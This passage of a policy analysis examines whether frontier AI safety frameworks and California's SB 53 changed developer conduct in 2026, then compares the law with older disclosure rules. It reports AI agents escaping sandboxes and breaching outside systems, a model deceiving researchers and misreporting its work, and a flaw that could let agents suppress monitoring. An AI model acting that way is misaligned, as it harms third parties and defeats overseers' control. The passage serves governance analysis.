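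On the other reading, OpenAI's published assurances gave California something to enforce. A deception claim requires a statement to compare with the facts. If OpenAI had never described its testing in public, Bonta would have had to rely on unfairness and nuisance, and persuade a judge that the tests were too dangerous without quoting the company's own standard. SB 53 requires large developers to keep publishing how they manage catastrophic risk, so they can't stop making public statements about it. Other prosecutors and injured customers could use those documents too.

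This second argument holds for public promises, but the suit is weak evidence that SB 53 was needed to produce them. OpenAI was publishing safety promises years before the law, and Bonta doesn't attribute the assurances in his introduction to any document the Act required. The suit might even lead companies to make fewer voluntary disclosures, since he uses OpenAI's own reports against the company. The state would then depend more on what SB 53 requires companies to disclose.

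SB 53 matters more for breaches that haven't harmed anyone. California brought its nuisance claim only after agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Leaving a risk tier for loss of control out of a framework injures nobody, and few customers could claim that it deceived them, so the older laws offer little help unless the state treats the omission as a breach of SB 53. The Midas Project has made that kind of allegation, but without a ruling, companies don't know how precisely they must follow their own frameworks.

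## Whether frameworks have delayed or stopped any training or release

No court has ruled on how closely a company must follow its framework, so the best evidence of whether frameworks constrain developers is what developers did in 2026. A framework constrains a company if it leads the company to do something it otherwise wouldn't have, such as pausing a training run, delaying a release, limiting who may use a model, or adding a safeguard. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting deployment separately from conditions for halting development. A company that halts deployment of a model can still make it more capable.

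OpenAI and Anthropic both reported steps of this kind during the year. Nearly everything known about them comes from the two companies.

| Decision | Trigger | Did the company's framework call for it? | Did any law? | How long | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withholds Mythos from the public (April) | The model's hacking ability | No, the voluntary policy has no threshold for cyberattacks | None known | Open-ended | Anthropic moved staff to security work |
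| OpenAI pauses some training (July and August) | The attack on Hugging Face | It called for a review of safeguards, but not a pause | None known | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Work resumed under tighter controls |
| Anthropic pauses some tests and training environments (summer) | Its models' unauthorised actions | No matching promise in the voluntary policy | None known | Several weeks, longer for some environments | Most training resumed |
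| OpenAI slows work on Astra (7 August) | Tests that couldn't rule out Critical ability | Yes | Only if SB 53 covers the Preparedness Framework | 25 days until OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient | Release, with limits on advanced hacking |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models (20 September) | A research model reached the internet | Arguably | Same doubt as for Astra | 11 days | Training resumed offline |
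| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (late September) | Poor behaviour in internal tests | Arguably | Only if OpenAI judged the catastrophic risk unacceptable | OpenAI replaced the model | GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November |

### Astra and the Critical threshold

The slowdown of Astra is the clearest case of a framework affecting a company's conduct. On the night of 6 August, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out that Astra had Critical ability in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day, announced stricter isolation, monitoring of every use of Astra as an agent, and a pause in whatever internal work on the model didn't yet meet the new security controls.

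The framework required OpenAI to slow the release of Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The article says this may have been the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns. Astra played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, so OpenAI wasn't responding to anything the model had done outside its tests.

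On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical. The model had found and used two flaws unknown to the software's makers during an internal benchmark, and had built working attacks on a well-defended browser and operating system. One of the two ways to reach the Critical threshold is to do this in "many" such systems. OpenAI could have argued that two systems aren't many and left Astra at High. Instead it applied its April 2025 definition and chose the stricter label, though customers can also learn from the label how capable the model is.

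The framework's promise to "halt further development" had less effect than its wording suggests. OpenAI stopped only the work that didn't meet its new controls and continued smaller-scale training. The promise was written for a model that was both confirmed Critical and inadequately protected, and OpenAI never publicly treated Astra as both. The announcement that designated Astra Critical also declared its safeguards good enough for release.

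Whether OpenAI kept the promise in August depends on whether a model counts as reaching a threshold when OpenAI can't rule out that it has. OpenAI says in its Governance Framework that it has treated models this way. If that test applied in August, OpenAI had to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. It could answer that the controls it listed on 7 August specified those safeguards, and that it had paused whatever didn't yet comply.

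In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of disallowed requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI initially limited Astra's most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers, and warned that its extra checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. Its framework doesn't set a refusal rate that a Critical model must reach, so outsiders can see that protection improved but can't tell whether it was sufficient.

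Nobody outside OpenAI can say how long the slowdown delayed the release, because the company hadn't announced a date. Astra was judged safe enough to release only 25 days after the first warning.

### The pauses that followed incidents

The attack on Hugging Face led to a broader stop than the one for Astra. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case what could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. OpenAI said the cost and the delays to its research were great.

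The Preparedness Framework did not require this pause. OpenAI promises to halt development only for Critical models, and it had classified GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, as High. The closest commitment is that OpenAI will "review the sufficiency of our safeguards" if it finds evidence that they aren't working as expected. OpenAI could do that while training continued.

The September pause came after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. In July, OpenAI had noticed suspicious activity only after the attack on Hugging Face was over. When it replayed the July activity through the new system, the first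 alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its own research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and misconfigured services that let them escape and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these before restarting and now trains its frontier models without live internet access.

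This second pause fits the framework better than the first. By September OpenAI had a model it classified as Critical, and the framework requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk while such a model is being developed. An escape is a good reason to doubt that the safeguards are sufficient. But the company's account begins with the escape, and OpenAI might have paused after an escape regardless of what the framework required.

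Outsiders also have only limited evidence that the repairs worked. METR and Redwood Research found several more weaknesses when they did a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). One could have let agents prevent monitoring of hundreds of their actions. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the groups hadn't verified this.

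Anthropic also paused work. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the decision to two sets of events. The first was the three break-ins Anthropic had disclosed on 30 July. The second came to light on 4 August, when the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of its tests.

Anthropic stopped outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. It also paused training in its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, but did not pause all training. OODA Loop reported that most reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of August, though some environments were still paused pending a manual review or better monitoring.

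Anthropic paused some of its training about six months after withdrawing its general pledge to pause. It said it needed time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). At the time, its voluntary policy promised delay only in two competitive situations, and Anthropic didn't claim to be in either.

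### Mythos and GPT-6.1 Astra

Anthropic's decision in April not to release Mythos to the public was also about cybersecurity, according to Gizmodo. Around the same time, the company began moving staff, including about 150 product engineers, to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams stopped developing new features. These choices were costly for a software company, but they didn't follow from a capability threshold, because the voluntary policy has none for cyberattacks. The compliance framework may contain a relevant commitment, but Anthropic doesn't seem to have cited one as its reason.

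OpenAI's reported decision to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October, is harder to classify. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that the model disregarded instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, relays a New York Times report that the model fell short of OpenAI's safety standards.

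Two documents could have required the delay. The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to have adequate safeguards against misalignment before it releases a model with Critical ability. OpenAI can show that the safeguards are adequate by, for example, providing evidence that the model reliably follows instructions. Under the Governance Framework, which SB 53 makes binding, OpenAI commits not to release a model whose remaining catastrophic risk is unacceptable. If OpenAI had judged GPT-6.1's remaining risk unacceptable, releasing the model would have been illegal.

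OpenAI gave a milder explanation in public, saying the model wasn't as good as the company wanted at staying within its authority or at telling users what work it had done (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). These safety problems are also product defects. A bank that asks an agent to reconcile its accounts doesn't want the agent to open other files and then misreport what it did. OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to hold the model back even if the risk of a catastrophe was small.

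OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, 17 to 47 days after the October date it had planned for GPT-6.1. The release came one day after California sued the company and shortly before Anthropic's stock market debut. On 18 November, OpenAI cited GPT-6.1 as an example of how it paces development, and said that new requirements, including a "safety case" for each model, slow its releases.

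### Thresholds that stopped nothing

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February as soon as it had classified the model as High in cybersecurity. Its framework allows this if the safeguards are adequate, but The Midas Project disputes that they were.

The test that led to the attack on Hugging Face is a more serious example. OpenAI's framework was in force throughout June and early July, yet the company let its evaluations continue even as staff saw agents getting around controls. California alleges that this resulted from a culture that put growth and fast development ahead of safety, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI disputes the state's case.

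Thresholds were poorly suited to catching this danger because they measure a model's capabilities, while the incidents of 2026 happened because of how models behaved when a task was hard or a control was weak. In July OpenAI described an internal model that kept looking for ways to act outside its sandbox, where earlier models would have stopped and gone back to the user. Long-range autonomy, the capability that made this persistence dangerous, isn't one of the three with a threshold. In 2025, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already raised concerns about the cyber thresholds, partly because cybersecurity was the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment.

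Anthropic's checks before release had a similar problem. The company admits that they "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no legitimate solution, which shows whether a model will break the rules when it can't succeed within them.

A company can also avoid a threshold by changing it. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk (Fortune, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, 2025), saying that persuasion didn't meet its definition of severe harm. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified its threshold for automated research, which made the threshold harder to cross. Both changes narrowed what would trigger a precaution, but nobody appears to have shown that either company made its change to let a particular model through. OpenAI didn't loosen its cyber threshold as Astra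 approached it.

### Framework, law or something else

OpenAI's monitoring rules help separate the effect of the framework from that of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol was rated High both before and after the attack, and the framework's text stayed the same. It was only after the attack that OpenAI began to require monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that use tools, on any model at least as capable as Sol. The framework therefore can't explain the new requirement.

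From 7 August, a second OpenAI rule, which applied only to Astra, required monitoring whenever anyone ran the model with tools, even outside training and evaluation. OpenAI tied this rule to Astra's possible Critical ability, which makes it the best candidate for a safeguard adopted because of a threshold. But the attack may also have contributed, since OpenAI had disclosed it less than three weeks earlier and was already rebuilding its defences. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) links the company's new safety practices to both events.

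There is less evidence that SB 53 made a difference. OpenAI's announcements of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September don't mention the Act or any other statute, and a White House official told Axios that the company had informed the administration of the delay voluntarily. Neither fact proves much, because a company afraid of a lawsuit would seldom say so in public. Bonta served his subpoena at the end of September, after OpenAI had begun both of its training pauses, and sued in November, so his actions can't have caused the pauses, though OpenAI may have expected a subpoena or lawsuit.

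Frameworks also led to similar precautions before SB 53 became law. Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. A month later, OpenAI set out extra safeguards, testing and security controls as its models approached the High threshold for biology. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was applying the same principle to Astra. If a company took such precautions when its promises were voluntary, taking them again in 2026 is not evidence that the legal duty changed its behaviour. SB 53 might still have made the promises harder to abandon, but these cases don't test that, because the law isn't known to have stopped any company from abandoning one.

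Even if OpenAI had a legal motive, it might not have come from California's SB 53. The company wrote its Governance Framework to satisfy both that law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, so a lawyer who advised against a release could have had either in mind.

The evidence that commercial interest explains these delays is mixed. By 1 December, OpenAI was saying that its pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had made such choices without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Anthropic said that it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for new frontier models by six weeks for reasons unrelated to any incident. A company that cared only about speed would have avoided these delays. But after another attack on an outside company, OpenAI could have lost customers, faced legal fees and perhaps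 been barred from training models at all. OpenAI's two training pauses were also short, totalling 25 days, not counting the longer hold on its largest run.

Public pressure probably contributed to the pauses too, though its effect is hard to separate from that of the incidents behind it. OpenAI announced its two-week pause only after it had ended, while many other workloads were still stopped. Anthropic announced its pause after most of its reinforcement learning had resumed. This timing suggests that neither company paused mainly for publicity. But the incidents had become public in July, so both knew that journalists, customers and officials were watching.

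Anthropic's conduct gives some idea of what OpenAI would have done without a published framework. Both companies were subject to SB 53 and had models escape their controls, but only OpenAI had a general promise to halt development at a threshold. Anthropic still paused some training after its incidents, as OpenAI did, and withheld a powerful hacking model from the public although no cyber threshold required it to. OpenAI would therefore probably have paused after the attack on Hugging Face anyway, and might also have restricted Astra's hacking abilities.

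The comparison is limited because Anthropic had followed its own framework since 2023 and had staff assigned to carry it out, so its conduct doesn't show how a company that had never written one would behave. Anthropic also did nothing quite like OpenAI's announcement of 7 August, which set out restrictions within a day of an internal finding about an unreleased model. OpenAI's framework had a name for that finding and listed what should follow. Without the framework, OpenAI might have taken many of the same precautions later, or without telling anyone.

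OpenAI's internal records could settle the question. The company has promised to document its Safety Advisory Group's decisions and the reasons for them, which should show what the group thought the framework required when it slowed work on Astra. The public can't read these records, though some may come out in California's lawsuit.

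## How disclosure laws have worked in other fields

SB 53 is too new for anyone to measure its effects reliably. Older disclosure laws have been in force for decades, so economists have had time to compare firms that had to publish with firms that didn't. Publication changed what firms did in some fields, while in others they published what the law required and carried on as before.

### Hygiene grades in Los Angeles restaurants

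In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county passed an ordinance requiring restaurants to display their health inspection grade in the window. Inspectors had been scoring restaurants for years, so the only change was that diners could see the result.

Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, studied the hygiene grade cards that Los Angeles County restaurants display. They combined every inspection in the county from 1996 to 1998 with tax records of revenue for 13,544 restaurants and with hospital admissions across California. They estimated that the cards raised inspection scores by about 5 percent. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue didn't depend on its score, but afterwards an A brought in about 5 percent more revenue than a B. Hospital admissions for foodborne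 illness fell by 20 percent, which suggested that scores rose because kitchens had become cleaner and not just because inspectors had become more generous.

The famous 20 percent figure hasn't held up well. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reproduced it, then extended the hospital data to cover 1983 to 2009. The longer record shows that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had hit the south of the state. Admissions in Los Angeles peaked in 1994 and were already falling when the grade cards were introduced. The rest of California had no comparable peak, so admissions there had less far to fall. As a check, the paper applied the original method to other Southern California counties, which hadn't changed their grading, and found almost the same "effect".

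Jin and Leslie replied that the decline still appears when Los Angeles is compared with central and northern California, though it isn't statistically significant when compared with the rest of southern California. They suggest that the Los Angeles rule might also have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties, which is possible but can't explain a fall that began about four years before the cards were introduced.

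The criticism doesn't show that the cards failed to prevent illness. In an earlier working paper, Ho and colleagues explained that a few outbreaks cause most of the hospital admissions, so better research designs couldn't reliably detect even a substantial effect. They also didn't re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so the Los Angeles evidence still supports the claim that publicity changed what diners and restaurants did, but not the claim that it made people healthier.

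The reliability of inspection scores also depends on the inspectors. Daniel Ho's *Fudging the Nudge* covers more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions. According to the Transparency Policy Project, Ho found grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York.

The hygiene grade cards supplemented an existing legal minimum. Inspectors couldn't punish a restaurant that scored above 60, according to Choices Magazine, and only a quarter of the county's restaurants had A-grade hygiene before 1998. Publicity gave restaurants above the minimum a reason to improve, while inspectors could still deal with the worst ones. SB 53 relies on publicity both to encourage improvement and to deal with the worst developers.

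### Toxic chemicals and the fall in reported emissions

A 1986 federal law requires American manufacturers to report how much of each listed chemical every plant releases each year. The government publishes the figures in the Toxics Release Inventory. Companies have reported large declines since it began, especially in the chemical industry, but it is hard to determine how much of the decline was real and how much of it resulted from disclosure. Many writers nonetheless treat the inventory as proof that disclosure can reduce pollution.

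The list grew from about 300 substances to more than 600 by 1995, and the government also added new industries. Bui points out in *Disclosure as a Regulatory Instrument for the Environment* that the raw totals therefore understate the reduction.

Companies report their own figures, so a lower number may reflect a change in how the company estimated its releases rather than a cleaner plant. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, which compares states that adopted pollution-prevention programmes at different dates, shows that reported releases could go up or down when regulators monitored plants more closely, depending on whether the regulators could verify the reports.

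Totals measured by weight can also mislead. Suppose a plant releases 100 tonnes of a mild solvent and one tonne of a potent carcinogen. If it cuts the solvent by 40 tonnes, its total falls by about 40 percent, but its neighbours are hardly safer. Similarly, Doshi, Dowell and Toffel found that large firms reduced their overall emissions but, relative to smaller firms, didn't significantly reduce the most harmful ones.

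Disclosure also wasn't the only pressure on these companies, so nobody can attribute the whole decline to the inventory. More than 1,200 firms joined the 33/50 programme of the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and pledged to cut 17 important pollutants by more than the law required. Meanwhile, several states were making manufacturers write pollution-prevention plans.

Home buyers don't seem to have followed the published figures on toxic releases closely, since even large declines raised the prices of houses near the plants by no more than 0.5 percent. Organised groups may have mattered more than ordinary neighbours. Among 11,353 facilities tracked from 1991 to 1997, the share that reduced their releases was higher in states where more people belonged to conservation groups. This is only a correlation, since such states may also have had stricter regulators.

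A newer disclosure rule requires power companies to report the greenhouse gas emissions of plants above a certain threshold. According to the Niskanen Center's *Public disclosure affects emission rates at fossil fuel fired power plants* (2024), companies with plants on both sides of the threshold lowered emission rates at the plants that had to report, but moved production to those that didn't and raised their rates by 25 to 60 percent.

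An AI developer could do something similar by keeping its riskiest models in-house, where they need no transparency report. Outsiders would then see reassuring reports about the released models.

### Laws that make firms write their own plan

Restaurants and factories had to publish results. SB 53 is closer to **management-based regulation**, which requires a firm to study its own hazards and write a plan for controlling them. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) distinguishes this from the usual kinds of regulation, in which the regulator either specifies equipment or methods or sets a result that the firm must achieve.

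Rules issued in 1996 have required American meat and poultry processors to write their own safety plans. A firm charts each stage of production, identifies what could go wrong, and chooses the points at which it can control the danger. It sets a limit for each point, decides how often to check it, and says what it will do if a check fails. A company that cooks chicken might name the oven as a control point, require every batch to reach 74°C, measure the temperature hourly, and hold back any batch that falls short.

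A frontier safety framework has much the same structure as a food processor's safety plan. The capability threshold corresponds to the temperature limit, the model evaluation to the thermometer, and the promised safeguard to holding back the batch. Neither the food processor nor the AI developer needs government approval before using its plan. The main difference is that capability thresholds lack the agreed meaning of a temperature limit such as 74°C.

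Coglianese and Lazer conclude that this approach can work well where firms differ too much for a single rule and where the regulator can't easily measure the result. Food inspectors traditionally checked carcasses by sight and smell, which can't detect bacteria, while processors knew their own machinery. A firm that chooses its own precautions may also find cheaper or better ones, and its managers are more likely to think them reasonable.

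Frontier AI clearly meets the measurement condition, since nobody can directly measure the probability that a model will contribute to a catastrophe. It meets the other condition less clearly, because there are only about five large frontier developers and they use broadly similar methods. But those methods change so fast that a detailed rule that fits this year's models might not fit next year's, which creates much the same difficulty for a regulator.

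The older laws give officials far more power than SB 53 does. The food safety agency may read a processor's plan and records and take its own samples. It can also find a firm in violation for having a plan that doesn't meet the government's requirements, even if the firm followed that plan. After an accident at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people in 1984, the United States adopted similar rules for plants that handle dangerous chemicals. Plant operators must audit their compliance every three years, and the EPA and state agencies can inspect plants without notice to check whether they are following their plans.

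In *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations*, Coglianese and Nash call the government in such a system a "meta-regulator". It directs firms to regulate themselves but keeps the power to oversee whether their internal management is adequate. California told firms to regulate themselves but largely gave up that oversight power, since OES can't inspect a laboratory and no official may reject a framework for being too weak.

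The best evidence that mandatory planning changes conduct comes from the 14 states that adopted laws in the 1990s requiring manufacturers to plan how they would reduce toxic pollution. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared plants in those states with plants elsewhere in the country, just over 31,000 in all. Plants that had to plan reduced their total releases by more and were more likely to cut pollution at its source.

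This is encouraging for SB 53, because the states didn't dictate the methods or the results. But Bennear relied on releases that the plants reported themselves, in pounds, so the doubts about the Toxics Release Inventory apply here too. The 14 states also weren't a random sample, and if their voters and officials were becoming more hostile to pollution, their plants might have improved faster even without the plans.

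A manufacturer that studies its waste may discover that it has been paying for chemicals and letting them escape, so planning can save it money. A developer that studies a dangerous model, by contrast, is more likely to discover that it should spend money or delay a product. Planning helps a company that has overlooked a problem, but it does much less when the company already knows the danger and would lose by dealing with it.

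### Statements that changed little

Disclosure laws on forced labour in supply chains are the usual example of disclosure that fails. Britain's Modern Slavery Act of 2015 requires large companies to publish a yearly statement of what they have done about the problem, and lets them state that they have done nothing. *Transparency's Ideological Drift* (Pozen, 2018) reviews the research on such laws and reports two main explanations for their poor results: the laws offer few meaningful remedies, and consumers can't interpret what companies publish. In one experiment, consumers couldn't tell a statement that complied with the law from one that didn't. Some critics think the statements do harm because they give companies good publicity for complying with a human rights law at almost no cost.

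An American rule on company boards is worded even more like SB 53. Since 2009, listed companies have had to report whether and how they consider diversity when nominating directors. A company can comply by accurately reporting that it does very little, as can a developer describing its "approach" to a risk. Pozen cites research that found the rule was probably not making boards more diverse.

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor test the tools each year for racial and gender bias, and to post the results. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students checked 391 employers for these audits and for the notices that employers must give to applicants. They found audits from 18 employers, less than 5 percent, and notices from 13.

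The count doesn't prove that the other employers broke the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether their tools fall under it. An employer with no covered tool looked the same from outside as one ignoring the law. SB 53 partly avoids this problem because its revenue and computing power tests are fairly objective, and people would notice if one of five well-known companies had no framework. But developers decide for themselves which incidents qualify for reporting, so after a year with no reports, the public wouldn't know whether any qualifying incidents had occurred.

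### Why disclosure works or fails

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil gave the most influential optimistic account in their book *Full Disclosure* (2007). They favour "targeted transparency", meaning simple information that reaches people when they are making a decision. Their model case was restaurant grades. If diners see a poor grade at the door and eat elsewhere, the owner loses money and cleans the kitchen. Like the supporters' argument for SB 53, this account depends on a series of steps, and it fails if readers don't respond to the information or the firm doesn't notice their response.

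Later work on San Francisco restaurants supports the emphasis on timing and form. *Digitizing Disclosure* found that after the review site Yelp displayed the city's hygiene scores, customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12 percent relative to higher-scoring ones. A conspicuous warning on the pages of the worst restaurants reduced these intentions by a further 9 percent and made those restaurants less likely to receive a second warning.

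Phillip Leslie himself warned against applying the lesson everywhere. In a 2005 article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business, he imagined report cards for health insurers. One grade couldn't serve both customers who want low prices and those who want the best care, and insurers might aim for the grade at the expense of what their patients need. This has happened with report cards for heart surgery. The economist David Dranove and his colleagues found that these made patients worse off overall because hospitals became choosier about whom they treated.

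The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider think such problems are normal. They argue that mandated disclosure "chronically fails to accomplish its purpose", because most people can't absorb the information or act on it. Worse, it can displace other protection. For example, Pozen cites a federal task force on home loans, which reported in 2000 that written disclosures alone hadn't helped poor borrowers, most of whom couldn't understand the terms. In some cases the paperwork had shielded lenders who may have deceived borrowers.

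Much of this criticism concerns consumers, but few people expect consumers to read a safety framework. A biosecurity researcher or a prosecutor is far better equipped to read one than a hurried borrower. The argument that disclosure can displace other protections applies more directly. A company that discloses a danger in a transparency report may later tell a court that its customers had fair warning, even though the people most at risk from a pathogen would be strangers who never saw the report.

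Pozen argues that the politics of disclosure changed. Reformers in the early twentieth century and again in the 1960s and 1970s used disclosure alongside direct rules, and were ready to add more rules, such as mandatory airbags, where information wasn't enough. Over later decades disclosure became "a stock substitute for more robust and direct regulation". American courts, for example, struck down limits on campaign spending while praising donor disclosure as the better remedy. In 2017 the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission proposed replacing rules on how internet providers treat traffic with a duty to be transparent about it.

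Bommasani and colleagues recount that the first federal tobacco regulation required only a line on each packet saying that smoking "may be hazardous". Manufacturers had lobbied for this wording in place of a stronger warning, and weak federal rules then overrode the states' efforts to do more.

Whether SB 53 is a substitute in this sense depends on what would have happened without it. Newsom had already vetoed the stricter SB 1047, so the realistic alternative in 2025 may have been no law at all. In 2026 he asked for wider incident reporting and a power to order shutdowns, which suggests he doesn't think disclosure has solved the problem. The tobacco precedent is more relevant to Congress, which would repeat it by preventing states from going beyond disclosure, but not by setting only a minimum.

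### How frontier AI laws compare

These cases suggest that disclosure is more likely to change firms' conduct when readers have a measure for comparing firms and some of those readers can reward or punish them. It also helps when someone verifies what firms publish, and when firms believe that stricter rules will follow if they don't improve.

| Condition | Restaurant grades | Toxics Release Inventory | Supply-chain statements | SB 53 |
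|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparable measure | One letter | Pounds of each chemical | None | None |
| Readers able to act | Diners | Environmental groups and regulators | Very few | A few experts, large customers, staff and the Attorney General |
| Verification | Public inspectors | Uneven | Little | No routine checks |
| Threat of stricter rules | Inspectors already enforced a minimum | Regulators could tighten pollution controls | Weak | Real but uncertain |

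Each AI developer chooses its own thresholds and tests, so readers can't compare the frameworks to see which company is more careful. Developers could report some results on a common scale, such as how often a model helps with dangerous requests from a shared set. But the heart surgery report cards illustrate the risk of doing this. If the test were known, a company could train its model to pass it without making the model safer in other situations.

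Disclosure laws depend on readers who can act on what they learn. A diner who avoids a dirty restaurant protects herself, but a bank that pays more for a carefully tested model mainly protects strangers, who would suffer most from a pathogen or an escaped agent. Even a fully informed customer therefore has only a weak reason to insist on safety, unless the fault would also harm the customer, as when an agent exceeds its authority. The evidence on toxic releases is more hopeful because it suggests that a few organised groups can make a difference even when few other people read the disclosures. The Midas Project has played this role for frontier AI, but its accusations have not yet led to a penalty.

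Just as closer monitoring could raise reported pollution, it could raise the number of incidents that laboratories report in California. If that number doubled after OES improved its checks, laboratories might have become more dangerous or more honest. Without some independent check on the reports, it would be impossible to tell which from the annual totals.

Innes and Sam (2008) found that firms joined the EPA's voluntary 33/50 programme partly because they expected regulators to scrutinise them less in return, and that pollution fell. A regulator can offer that bargain only if it already scrutinises firms, and California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) does very little of this. The threat AI developers face is new legislation. That threat has grown since the attack on Hugging Face, but a company that expects Congress to override state laws has less reason to take California's warnings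 seriously.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Restaurants serve meals every day and factories report emissions every year, so researchers could look for a change within a few years. But the kind of catastrophe SB 53 describes may not have happened by the time anyone wants to judge the law.

Suppose each of five developers has an independent one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance of no catastrophe over ten years is about 95 percent. If disclosure halved the risk, that would rise to about 97.5 percent. The law would have greatly reduced expected harm, but a decade without a catastrophe would look the same with or without it. Ho and colleagues couldn't isolate the effect of hygiene grades on illnesses that hospitalize a few people in every 100,000 each year, and isolating the effect of disclosure on AI catastrophes would be far harder.

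The rarity of catastrophes also weakens the incentive to be careful. A dirty restaurant loses customers every week, so its owner has a reason to clean it, but a reckless AI developer may go unpunished for years. Its investors may take this as proof that its safeguards were adequate. If a catastrophe then shows that they weren't, people will already have been harmed.

The rules for chemical plants are the closest match to frontier AI transparency laws, because both address rare disasters and require firms to plan. However, the strongest evidence for mandatory planning comes from Bennear's study of routine pollution, which is much easier to measure than rare disasters.

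To evaluate SB 53, researchers will have to measure something more frequent than catastrophes. They could track how often agents escape from test environments, how long a company takes to notice, or how many weaknesses outside testers find. OpenAI has detected escapes faster since July 2026, which is a measurable change of this kind. But a developer might get better at catching obvious escapes while its models learn subtler ones, so fewer or shorter incidents wouldn't necessarily mean a smaller chance of catastrophe.

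## Adding audits, minimum standards and regulators' powers

The older disclosure laws that changed firms' conduct usually came with other measures, such as an inspector or a legal minimum standard. SB 53 has neither. In 2025 and 2026, legislators and AI companies proposed several ways to add such measures without banning frontier models. Illinois will require yearly audits. New York's legislature passed a minimum standard and then dropped it. The European Commission, the executive of the European Union (EU), can now fine developers and restrict their models.

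### What an Illinois auditor will check

Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 (SB 315) on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require independent audits of large AI developers, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. California had cut audits from SB 53 less than a year earlier, but they met little resistance in Illinois, where LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate. Most of the bill's other duties come from California's and New York's laws, according to Latham & Watkins (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification.

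The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large frontier developer, from 2028, to publish a framework, comply with it, and hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties on the framework, transparency reports, summaries of internal risk and truthful statements. These duties include following the framework, so the auditor has to compare what the company promised with what it did.

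Alder, the imaginary developer, promised to have three outside specialists each spend 100 hours attacking a model's safeguards before release. The auditor can ask for the specialists' contracts and records of their hours. If each spent only 20 hours, the auditor must describe the shortfall, explain it and recommend improvements. Under SB 53 alone, the shortfall might never become known. The Act sets the audit's scope, so Alder couldn't narrow it as OpenAI narrowed METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

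The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the company has given real authority to the senior staff responsible for safety. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. Officials have no express right to the full text. If the company redacted the description of a breach as a trade secret, the Attorney General might have to go to court to read it.

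A yearly audit is also slow. If Alder skips the tests in February and the auditor reports in December, the public may not learn of the breach until January. OpenAI released GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra within about five months in 2026, so an audit could easily describe a breach involving a model its developer has already replaced.

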